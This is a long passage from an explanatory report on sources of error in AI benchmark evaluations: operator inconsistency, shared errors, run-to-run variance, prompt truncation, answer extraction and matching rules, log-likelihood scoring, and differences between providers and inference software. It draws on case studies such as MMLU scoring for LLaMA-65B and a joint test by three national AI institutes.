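Suppose the true correlation between coding score and usefulness is 1, and the programmers' ratings have a reliability of 0.81. If one operator runs the coding test once, and its reliability is 0.36, the expected observed correlation is about √(0.36 × 0.81) = 0.54. If three operators each run the test twice, its reliability rises to 0.64 and the expected correlation to √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72. Someone who saw only the 0.54 might conclude that the coding test measures the wrong thing, when the problem is that operators ran it inconsistently.

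Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation, but this estimate can exceed 1 if the reliability is poorly estimated. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same operator produces both measures and is lenient toward the same models each time, the shared leniency can raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it.

### Errors that every operator shares

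None of these statistics can detect an error that all the operators make, such as the 200-word limit in the earlier example. Suppose the three operators in the example had copied a setting that takes ten points off model A and nothing off model B. Model A's scores would become 71, 65 and 68, with an average of 68, so A would trail B by five points instead of leading by five. But the variance estimates would still be 8, 0, 12.5 and 2, and the coefficients would still be 0.36 and 0.64.

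The calculation attributes the ten missing points to model A because every operator found them missing. Kappa also misses errors that operators share, since it counts two graders who both accept a wrong answer as agreeing. The attenuation formula misses them too, because it allows only for random error. Comparing results with a known correct answer can expose shared errors.

*NIST interlaboratory studies involving DNA mixtures* (Butler, Kline and Coble, 2018) describes MIX13, a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST gave 108 forensic laboratories the same data from five mock cases in which several people's DNA was mixed. The laboratories received the charts that a DNA analyser produces, not physical samples, so differences between their conclusions came from interpretation and not from laboratory chemistry.

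In the fifth case, 74 of the 108 laboratories wrongly included a suspect whose DNA was not in the mixture, and only seven excluded him. A second opinion would have given a court little protection, because two of these laboratories picked at random would have had a 47% chance of both wrongly including him. NIST had made this case deliberately difficult, so the results do not give an error rate for ordinary casework. They show that a large majority of professional operators can agree on a wrong answer. The mistake came to light because NIST knew whose DNA it had used.

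### Examiner errors on intelligence tests

Psychologists can seldom use a fully crossed design for intelligence tests, because a child who took the same test six times would learn the answers. Instead, they usually have other people rescore the written record of one session (the protocol). The object being measured is then the protocol rather than the child, so the comparison covers only the examiner's scoring.

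Scoring alone can cause large variation. *WJ-III COG Administration Errors by Graduate Students* (Erichsen, 2014) describes a 1970 study in which graduate students scored the same protocol from the Wechsler intelligence scale for children. Their IQ scores for this one child ranged from 76 to 93, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Only 22% of the students arrived at the most common score, 80.

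Later researchers checked protocols from real sessions for errors. *Administration and Scoring Errors on the WISC-IV among Graduate Student Examiners* (Loe, Kadlubek and Marks, 2007) found errors on 98% of 51 protocols, with an average of 25.8 per protocol. Experience does not reliably prevent errors. *Wechsler Administration and Scoring Errors Made by Graduate Students and School Psychologists* (Viezel, Dumont and Willis, 2019) examined 295 protocols by students and practising psychologists and concluded that errors were normal. Common ones included adding up raw scores incorrectly and failing to ask a follow-up question when the rules required it.

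Counts like these are a poor measure of how much errors affect the result. Some studies count every failure to write down a child's answer, which breaks the procedure but may not change the score. It is more important to measure how much the IQ changes when somebody corrects the errors. *Evaluating the prevalence and impact of examiner errors on the Wechsler scales* (Styck and Walsh, 2016) is a meta-analysis of both the frequency of errors and their impact. In a series of studies by Slate and colleagues, which Erichsen summarises, correction changed the full-scale IQ on 46% to 88% of protocols.

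Most of the changes in scores are small. Zachar, Ray and colleagues (2002), in *WISC-III Administration, Clerical, and Scoring Errors Made by Student Examiners*, found that errors affected the IQ on two-thirds of protocols, by an average of 0.83 points. But Erichsen reports that 7% of protocols in the same study were off by more than 8 points. Small changes can also matter when a school applies a cut-off. In another study that Erichsen reviews, correcting the scores changed whether 2 of 104 children counted as having a learning disability.

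The errors on the Wechsler scales also tend to go in one direction. In the studies by Slate and colleagues, examiners usually gave a higher IQ than the child had earned. Comparing these examiners with one another would have missed the part of the error they shared. Slate's team detected it by rescoring the protocols against the rules in the manual.

Checking by colleagues often falls short of this standard. *Assessment of a model for achieving competency in administration and scoring* describes a course in which 23 psychology students tested someone with the adult Wechsler scale and then had their work checked. A faculty member found 176 errors, while the students found 21 in their own work and their fellow students found nine. Two of the students made errors large enough to change the IQ.

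Even a perfect rescoring of the written protocols misses errors that examiners make while giving the test. Erichsen watched 34 videos of student examiners giving a different intelligence test, the Woodcock-Johnson, and counted an average of 34.5 errors per session. Most often, the examiners departed from the wording of the instructions or mishandled the required feedback after wrong answers. The great majority of the errors left no trace in the written protocol. The errors were more likely to lower a child's score than to raise it, the opposite of the pattern in the Wechsler protocols. Analyzing only the written protocols would therefore understate the examiners' influence and misrepresent its direction.

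The choice of test adds further variation. In *Exchangeability of brief and abbreviated intelligence tests* (2011), a generalizability study, 40 college students each took four short intelligence tests, which two examiners then scored in turn. The paper reports average reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.96 for the tests, but the coefficient that allowed for differences between tests and between examiners was only 0.75. A psychologist who relied on the published reliability of one test would be too confident that a colleague using another test would get the same IQ.

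### Repeat error in tests of AI agents

Repeat error is easier to measure for AI models than for children, because a model can take the same test many times without learning the answers, as long as the operator starts each run afresh. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They ran twelve configurations (three models, each with two scaffolds and two temperature settings) ten times each on all the tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

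The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose its most probable next word, did not remove the variation. Small differences in how the computer rounds numbers or groups requests can still change a word, and the model then builds on the changed text. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then phrased its next step slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

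These figures allow a researcher to work out how many runs a comparison needs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs for each of the two agents is roughly:

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two agents takes two runs of each, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36. Many published comparisons use one run per agent, and Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

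The same reasoning applies when two laboratories disagree about one agent. Suppose they report 31% and 34% after one run each, and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference is then 2.1 points, so chance could easily explain the 3-point gap. If those were averages of ten runs each, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and the laboratories would have good reason to look for a difference between their set-ups. No number of runs in a single laboratory can reveal such a difference.

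The study also shows an interaction between the model and the scaffold, which the operator chooses. At the temperatures recommended for each model, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with the researchers' own minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a scaffold called R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had used R2E-Gym in training, solved 31.4% with the minimal scaffold and 34.4% with R2E-Gym. An operator using the minimal scaffold would therefore report that Devstral-2 was ahead by 32 points, while one using R2E-Gym would report a near tie. Repeat error of a point or two is small compared with a 32-point gap.

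Total scores also hide much of the variation in individual tasks, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early scaffold for software repair, reported six runs with scores between 17.3% and 18.7% and described the variance as relatively low. But the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once in the six runs, nearly twice its average score, so it often solved different tasks in different runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents operate business software, one agent's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software started every run in the same state. An operator who tests an agent on a handful of long tasks should therefore expect much more repeat error than the 500-task figures suggest.

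### A ranking that changed under audit

A researcher can also test how much a conclusion depends on one operator's decisions by reanalysing the same data. Sarkar (2026) did this in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* with a ranking of eight language models from an earlier part of the same project. The models had to list several times the parts of a prompt, such as rules and conditions, and Sarkar ranked them by how closely their repeated lists matched.

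To test how stable the ranking was, Sarkar randomly resampled the original prompts 10,000 times and ranked the models again each time. The model in last place stayed there in 99% of the usable samples, and the one above it kept its place in 86%. The top two each kept their places in 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. Sarkar could therefore identify the worst model but not the best, partly because the top model's score was based on three prompts and the runner-up's on 22.

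Sarkar collected the data in several rounds and gave some models the same prompt more than once. It was reasonable to keep either the result from the round with the larger time budget or the earliest result. Switching between these rules changed the figures for four of the eight models and the rank of three. The share of cases in which a model gave exactly the same list of parts every time fell from 27.6% to 20.5%. The models generated no new output, so the whole change came from the operator's choice of rule. Sarkar's first comparison understated the change because it replaced one row of the table instead of applying each rule throughout.

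The audit also found a possible execution error in an earlier version of the study, which had reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar's software recorded a connection failure whenever a request took more than 60 seconds, and models that reason at length before answering could easily take longer than that. Sarkar withdrew the claim but could not confirm the cause, because the provider had since retired the models.

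Consistency was also a poor guide to accuracy. Many of the prompts had their parts marked, so Sarkar could check the lists against a known answer. Mistral-large-3 was slightly more consistent than the much smaller Ministral-3, scoring 0.80 against 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical lists, but it found only 84% of the marked parts, compared with 94% for Ministral-3.

A second operator can no longer repeat the whole study because the provider withdrew four of the eight ranked models within ten weeks of the measurements. Sarkar saved 293 of the models' original outputs, so other researchers can still apply their own rules to those.

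## Prompts, output limits and answer extraction

Suppose an operator tests a model on this problem: "Pens come in boxes of 12. Mina buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pens. How many pens does she have left?" The reference answer is 69. The operator's software inserts the problem into a template, which adds instructions and often some worked examples, and shortens the prompt if it is too long for the model. The model writes until it produces an end marker or reaches a limit. A program called a parser then searches the text for the final answer, which the software compares with the reference answer.

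At each of these steps, a model that can do the arithmetic may still get a mark of zero:

| Step | What goes wrong | Why the answer counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The prompt does not ask for digits | The model writes "sixty-nine" and the parser finds no number |
| Shortening the prompt | The software removes the start, which contains the instructions | The model answers in a form that the parser does not recognise |
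| Stopping | The software stops the model at the first line break | The model begins with a blank line, so the parser gets no text |
| Output limit | The text breaks off after "7 × 12 = 84" | The parser takes the last number, 84 |
| Extraction | The parser always takes the last number | The model writes "She has 69 left of the original 84" |
| Matching | The software accepts only identical text | "69 pens" is not identical to "69" |

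The two mistakes that return 84 are especially hard to notice because a model that did not subtract the 15 pens would also answer 84. Only the full output shows which error occurred.

### Building the prompt

A prompt has to specify the answer format the parser accepts, and models differ in how reliably they follow it. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) asked two models to give their verdicts as either codes or labels. On FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset, 14.0% of the Llama model's cases contained an unusable answer with codes, against 8.2% with labels. On FEVER, a related dataset, Llama's rates were 6.5% with codes and 8.3% with labels. The Qwen model almost never gave an unusable answer on FEVER in either format. An operator who chose the format after trying only Qwen would have no reason to expect unusable answers from Llama.

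Long prompts carry another risk, because every model can process only a limited number of tokens at once. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined the code of 50 public repositories that train or evaluate models and found that two widely used evaluation packages, lm-evaluation-harness and lighteval, shorten an overlong prompt by removing its beginning. Both packages log a warning but record the item as complete, and neither counts how many prompts it has shortened.

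If a model can take 4,096 tokens and the prompt has 5,000, the software removes the first 904. These usually contain the instructions and the earliest worked examples, or the opening of the passage in a reading test. Removing the beginning is sensible because the question normally comes at the end, but it also makes the loss hard to notice, since the model still receives a question and answers it. If the software removed the end instead, the model would often have no question to answer, and its strange replies would attract attention. Masters and colleagues inferred this behaviour from the code, so their finding establishes that prompts can lose text unnoticed, but not how often this happens or how much it lowers scores.

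### Where the output stops

RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity test, stops the model at the first line break. This works if the model immediately writes its answer on one line. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first and reached a line break before giving an answer, so the parser received an empty text. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* reports that Qwen3.6's score rose by 85.9 percentage points after the stopping rule was removed, the model was given enough tokens to finish its reasoning, and the reasoning was removed before the answer was extracted. The stopping rule affected only one of the ten models in the audit, so an operator could have tried the software on any of the other nine without discovering the fault. A limit on output length lowered one model's score by 81 points.

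Output limits that suited older models can be far too low for models that reason at length. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with published weights, needs a limit above 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA-Diamond, although the answer to each question is a single letter. Some companies that serve the model impose lower limits, and some cut off answers before they reach the limit the operator requested.

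An output limit that is too low also produces a believable pattern of scores. Models tend to write more about hard problems, so the limit mostly cuts off answers to those. The model then does well on easy problems and badly on hard ones, just as a weaker model would. Raising the limit helps to show whether the limit or the model's ability caused the low scores, though some answers may still be unfinished. Epoch AI occasionally saw a model repeat part of its response until it ran out of tokens, which is the model's own failure.

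### Finding and matching the answer

Most parsers search for fixed patterns of text. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes one for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The parser looks for a number after four hash signs, then for a number in a typeset box, then for the phrase "the answer is", and finally takes the last standalone number. It failed to find an answer in fewer than 0.1% of outputs.

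A failure rate that low is only weak evidence that the parser extracts the right answers, because the last rule can find a number in nearly any piece of arithmetic. In the pens example, the parser would return 84 and report no failure. The paper also calculates how often the answers found by each rule are correct, which is more informative. If answers found by the last rule are wrong much more often than the others, the operator should read some of them.

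When a parser reports missing answers, the operator can calculate how much they could change the result. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) audited its own parser, which had found no answer in 4.0% to 6.0% of replies from three models in one part of the study. Recoding the missing answers in the least favourable way lowered the main correlation only from 0.86 to 0.84. Similarly, for an ordinary score, if 5% of a model's answers are missing and the operator counts them as wrong, a perfect parser could raise the score by up to 5 points. A 3-point lead over that model may therefore come entirely from extraction.

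This calculation requires the operator to record missing answers separately from wrong ones. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) does so, with separate categories for wrong answers, outputs that contain no usable answer, and failed requests. But its accuracy figures count all three as incorrect, so a reader needs the separate counts to know how much of a low score is due to mathematical errors.

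Matching can distort scores as much as extraction can. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 models with published weights on 15 tests and told the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They scored the outputs with text patterns and fixed matching rules, then compared the results with the verdicts of a language model that had read the whole answer. That model's verdicts agreed with people's on 97.5% of 3,212 checks. The table shows how many points three models lost under the fixed rules.

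| Model | Kind of test | Change in score | From extraction | From matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Finding answers in a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |

Llama-3 70B gave its mathematics answers in the wrong format more than 60% of the time. Some of these outputs may have been cut off, since the researchers limited every answer to 2,048 tokens. An operator who counted the missing answers would notice a problem. Counting them would not have helped with Gemma-3 27B, because the parser found an answer in nearly every output. The Gemma models often lost points because the rules measured how closely an answer's text overlapped with a short reference answer, and the models wrote more than the reference contained.

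These errors affect some models more than others, which changes their rankings. Under the fixed rules, Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places among the 36 models on multiple-choice tests, while Gemma-3 4B, a much smaller model, rose about six.

The choice of parser usually matters much less. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, changing the parser changed the scores of eight of the ten models, with a median gap of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. An operator who has seen several harmless gaps may therefore not expect one large enough to invalidate a comparison.

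One remedy is to have a language model extract the answers. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) did this, and its parsers were correct 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. It corrected for the remaining errors with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. People check a random sample of the answers, and the operator adds the average difference between their results and the parser's to the parser's score on the full set. Suppose the parser gives a score of 70% on 2,000 answers. On a random sample of 200, people give 74% and the parser 71%. The corrected score is 70 + (74 − 71) = 73%.

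### Why LLaMA-65B had two MMLU scores

Some harnesses need no parser because they compare the probabilities of the listed answers instead of having the model write one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the software can add up the logarithms of the token probabilities for each answer and find the most probable one. This is called log-likelihood scoring.

In 2023, Meta's model LLaMA-65B caused confusion by scoring far lower on the Open LLM Leaderboard than in Meta's own paper on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to three different programs, all described as running MMLU. The scores below are percentages, and guessing would give 25%.

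| Program | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA-65B | Falcon-40B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, from Stanford | The letter that the model writes | 63.7 | 57.1 | 25.6 |
| Original code, from Berkeley | The most probable of the letters A to D | 63.6 | 55.8 | 26.2 |
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, early version | The most probable full answer, with letter and text | 48.8 | 52.7 | 33.3 |

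The gap between 63.7 and 48.8 came mainly from which text the software scored. The Berkeley code compared the probabilities of four single letters, whereas EleutherAI's harness compared those of four complete answers of different lengths. The difference between written answers and probabilities does not explain the gap, because the Berkeley code also used probabilities and its score for LLaMA-65B was within 0.1 points of HELM's.

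Length matters because every extra token lowers the total probability. Suppose the right answer has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and a wrong answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.3. The sums of the natural logarithms are:

right answer: 8 × ln 0.5 = −5.5

wrong answer: 3 × ln 0.3 = −3.6

The wrong answer scores higher, with a sum of −3.6. If the operator divides each sum by the number of tokens in the answer, the right answer scores higher, at −0.7 against −1.2. Both rules have reasonable uses.

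The choice of program also changed the ranking. LLaMA-65B scored higher than Falcon-40B under two of the programs and lower under the third. GPT-NeoX-20B scored close to chance when it had to choose a letter but reached 33.3% when the software scored complete answers. Perhaps it could recognise a plausible statement but not connect it to the right letter.

A bug may also have affected the scores. Commenters on Hugging Face's site reported that the early harness split text into tokens in a way that put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. The evidence is weak, but such a bug would help explain why LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points and Falcon-40B only about four. In any case, it was a mistake to treat 48.8 and the score in Meta's paper as measurements of the same thing. Contributors later changed EleutherAI's harness to match the original code. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding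 (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) tested the major models with standardised prompts and written letter answers, and published every prompt and answer.

The two kinds of scoring now usually give similar results. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* found that the choice between them affected eight of ten models, by a median of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9. The choice matters most when a model hedges. Masters and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that discusses the options in a GPQA question without clearly choosing one. OpenAI's simple-evals package would find no letter and mark the answer wrong. The log-likelihood version in lm-evaluation-harness would probably mark the same model right, because it doesn't require a written answer.

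### The three-institute trial of November 2024

Government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran into several of these problems when they tested the same model together. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the trial, which was meant to work out how countries could test models jointly. The teams chose Llama-3.1 405B, a leading open model at the time, and familiar public tests. They knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0, a reading test, were already too easy to separate strong models, but the scores were not the purpose of the trial. The teams met weekly, recorded their settings, and used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect.

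On GSM8K, all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore got 89.9%, more than five points away from the highest score. The teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found differences in how they extracted answers and how many tokens they allowed for reasoning. After they had fixed the code, the results were:

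| Institute | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (originally 89.9%) |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 |

Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so well over half of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the set-up. The report does not show how much of the 6.3-point drop came from fixing extraction and how much from changing token limits. The original accuracy of 89.9% looked plausible, and Singapore might well have published it if it had worked alone.

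The remaining difference between the British and American results is 1.6 points, about twice its standard error if the ± figures are standard errors. The British team's worked examples may have had a small effect, or the difference may be due to chance.

SQuAD2.0 asks questions about a passage and includes some that the passage can't answer. The score, called F1, combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer it includes). Here, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts:

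| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

This gap is wider than the one on GSM8K, but it did not come from an error. On GSM8K, the teams wanted to know how many problems the model could solve with eight examples and room to reason. Singapore's code produced a wrong figure, which its staff replaced. On SQuAD2.0, the British team tested the model with simple instructions, and the American team tested it after somebody had spent time improving the prompt, so neither figure needed correcting. Someone who wants to know how the model will serve ordinary users might prefer 73.3, but 82.7 is the better guide to what it can do with effort.

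The results do not show why the American prompt worked better. It added both reasoning and detailed instructions, so their effects can't be separated. The detailed instructions may have improved the model's reading, or they may have led it to write short answers that matched the reference text. In the second case, part of the 9.4-point gap would come from scoring rather than comprehension.

The American team also tested the model in 14 languages on MMLU's translated version, MMMLU. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team had supplied all its worked examples of reasoning in English. The network suggested translating them in future tests, which would show whether using English examples had widened the gap.

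### How much wording matters now

The strongest recent claim that small changes in wording matter comes from *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers changed only the character that separates one worked example from the next, trying 30 that are neither letters nor digits. On MMLU, the difference between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could put any of these models first by choosing the character. Larger models were also affected. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with the @ sign and 33.0% with a question mark.

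However, the difference between the best and worst scores overstates the risk to an ordinary test. GPT-4o's mean score across the characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark's score was about four standard deviations below the mean and alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Few operators would separate their examples with question marks. A line break is a much more likely choice, and it gave good results. Telling the model which character separated the examples also helped, raising Qwen's score by 14.2 points.

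Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) report an even larger swing in *Augur*. Their system recommends one of five actions for a planned product or policy change: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. Their version of Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned for the task, got none of 11 cases right with a generic prompt and eight right (73%) with the system's usual prompt. Eleven cases are very few, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the prompts were equally good, the probability that all eight cases with differing results would favour the same prompt is only 0.8%.

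The 0% does not measure the model's judgement, though. With the generic prompt, the models in this comparison gave verdicts such as "delay_release" and "rollback", which the software counted as wrong because they are not among the five permitted labels. Fine-tuning had made the model so dependent on the usual prompt that it did worse than the untuned model when the prompt changed.

Epoch AI found much less variation when it tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Scores varied about as much when it reran a single implementation. Epoch AI concluded that the prompt typically has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests like this one.

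That conclusion is reasonable, but the test has only 198 questions. For one run with a score of 77%, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points. Epoch AI's result makes a 30-point effect very implausible for these prompts, but it can't exclude an effect of 4 or 5 points, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring explains the large swings others had reported. In their account, models mostly give the same answers when a prompt's wording changes but express them differently, and rigid scoring marks some of those answers wrong. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answers and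 a language model judged them, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

This comparison changes two things at once, because log-likelihood scoring uses probabilities and the judge reads written answers. It shows that log-likelihood scores can be very unstable, but not that a parser misread what Gemma-2 wrote. The results on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, are better evidence about parsing. There, a rule-based parser recognised equivalent expressions, such as different ways of writing a fraction. The ranking of the models was almost equally stable with this parser and with the judge (average correlations of 0.96 in both cases), so a careful set of rules was enough to keep the ranking stable.

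The claim that models mostly give the same answers has weaker support. Hua and colleagues checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA-Diamond, changing the template changed whether Gemma-2's answer was correct on 48% of the questions, even though people marked the answers. The total score can still stay fairly steady, as it does for software-repair agents. If the model had an independent 50% chance of answering each question in that 48% correctly, its total on 198 questions would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which fits the modest variation that Epoch AI saw in another model.

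*Augur* reports a case that rigid scoring can't explain. Khedar and colleagues added a block to their usual prompt that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging. On 50 cases, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 46% to 80%, Claude Opus 4.8 from 44% to 68%, and GPT-5.2 from 38% to 66%. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B rose from 62% to 78%, although the software had already found a valid label in all 50 of its answers, so the definitions must have changed its verdicts and not just their format. The fine-tuned model beat all three others before the change, but afterwards the researchers found no significant difference between it and any of them.

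Hua and colleagues are therefore right that poor scoring can create large swings, and an operator should rule it out before calling a model unstable. But their argument covers only differently worded prompts for the same task. Leaving out what the labels mean makes the question itself less complete, and even recent models then have to guess what the operator wants. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* also found that the prompting mode changed the scores of all ten models it tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by a median of 7 points and a maximum of 40.

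When a language model replaces rigid rules as the judge, scores can also depend on how the judge's prompt is worded, a risk that *JudgeSense* (2026) says operators should measure. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two judge prompts with the same meaning on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven of ten. Those judges chose the better of two responses, which leaves more room for disagreement than comparing an answer with a known solution. For that easier task, Hua and colleagues found that switching judge models hardly changed the scores.

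## Whether the intended model was tested

An operator can word the prompt well, allow long answers and extract every answer correctly, yet still publish a score for something other than the model she names. To test a large model, she usually sends its name and a question to a company that runs it and returns text, rather than running the model on her own computer. The table lists what lies between the name and the text.

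| Layer | What it does | How a wrong setting can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Runs the model and sells access to it | It cuts some answers short, so the model looks slightly weaker |
| Interface | Carries requests and replies in a fixed format | It ignores an option that it does not support, and the model answers without it |
| Numerical precision | Sets how exactly the computer stores the model's numbers | Coarser numbers cost some accuracy, but the text stays fluent |
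| Inference software | Loads the model and computes each next token | A default setting changes the model's choice of words |
| Chat template | Adds the markers that the model saw around messages in training | An extra marker lowers accuracy, but the model still answers |
| Reasoning setting | Sets how much the model reasons before it answers | The model reasons less than the operator asked and answers anyway |
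| Safety filter | Blocks a request or sends it to another model | The grader marks a blocked answer wrong, or credits the named model with the other model's answer |

Most of these faults bias the score to varying degrees, because the score still depends on the named model. But when a filter sends the question to another model, that model's answer is substituted for the named model's, as when the wrong ear hears the tone in a hearing test.

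### The lost reasoning setting

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B can reason at three levels of effort. In an experiment on providers, Epoch AI ran the model on GPQA-Diamond at each level. Epoch AI reached some providers through OpenRouter, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to many companies. OpenRouter did not send the correct effort level to one of these companies, Amazon Bedrock, and gpt-oss scored the same there at all three levels.

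If Bedrock ran the model at one effort level throughout, at most one of the three labels was right. An operator who had requested only high effort would have had little reason to doubt the label, because the right model would have returned normal answers. She would have published the result as gpt-oss's score at high effort.

Varying the reasoning setting can expose the fault, because the score stays the same when it should change. Masking in the hearing test exposes a fault in the opposite way, through a threshold that changes when it should stay the same. Equal scores aren't conclusive, because extra reasoning may not help with questions that are very easy or far too hard for the model. The operator can check by running the three levels at another provider or by counting the tokens the model uses for reasoning.

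Token counts can also show that a setting had little effect. In tests described in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model and allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per message, but two models from one developer used hardly any. The counts don't show whether the setting never reached the models or the models reason little on such tasks. In either case, reporting only the "high" setting would mislead readers.

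An interface can drop other features too. Many operators send every request in OpenAI's Chat Completions format, because nearly all providers accept it. But Epoch AI notes that Anthropic supports only some of its features in that format. On tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the common format. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both developers benefit when operators use their interfaces and get higher scores.

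### Provider errors that count as wrong answers

In the same experiment, Epoch AI tested four other open-weight models: GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B, and two versions of Kimi K2. It ran each model on GPQA-Diamond four times per provider and averaged the scores, keeping everything except the provider the same. If a request still failed after three retries, Epoch AI counted the question as wrong. Scores differed between providers for every model, though by varying amounts.

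Some of the differences came from errors that had nothing to do with the models' knowledge of science:

- Six providers often rejected requests because too many had arrived, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter.
- At least three returned empty or cut-off replies that had not reached the token limit.
- Three enforced lower token limits than they advertised, even when Epoch AI had requested more.
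- A few requests ran past the ten-minute time limit.

Suppose a model can answer 80% of the questions, but one request in ten fails permanently and is marked wrong. If the failures are unrelated to difficulty, the model will score 0.9 × 80% = 72%. A slightly weaker model could get the same score without any failed requests, so readers would have to check the log to learn that a tenth of the questions never got an answer.

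Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in this experiment only, because it wanted to measure the providers. Before it publishes scores on its benchmarking site, it makes sure that no errors remain, except in pathological cases. Both rules suit their purposes, but someone who took a score from the experiment as a measure of GLM-4.6 would be attributing errors caused by a busy server to the model.

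Providers had noticeably more trouble with the new GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3. Epoch AI says this is common after a release and providers fix the bugs over time. Independent testers want to publish as soon as a model comes out, so they often test it when the service is least reliable.

The experiment is stronger evidence that providers matter, but it is less reliable for measuring small differences between them, because Epoch AI ran the test four times to save money instead of its usual 8 to 32. OpenRouter paid for the requests on its platform, although Epoch AI kept editorial control. The ranking company Artificial Analysis also found differences between providers in a larger test, which ran gpt-oss-120B at high effort on a mathematics competition 32 times per provider (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

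A forwarding service can also send different questions in one test to different providers. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British election manifestos. Social scientists are often advised to choose a model with published weights and set the temperature to zero. Higton and colleagues show that this does not make results reproducible if the service can change the provider behind the same model name.

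### The same weights in different inference software

Operators who run a model themselves avoid the provider's faults, but they still have to choose inference software. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much this choice matters. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on four tests, using five popular programs and a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers. They kept the hardware, numerical precision and prompts the same, set the temperature to zero, and processed one question at a time. They averaged each result over twelve random seeds.

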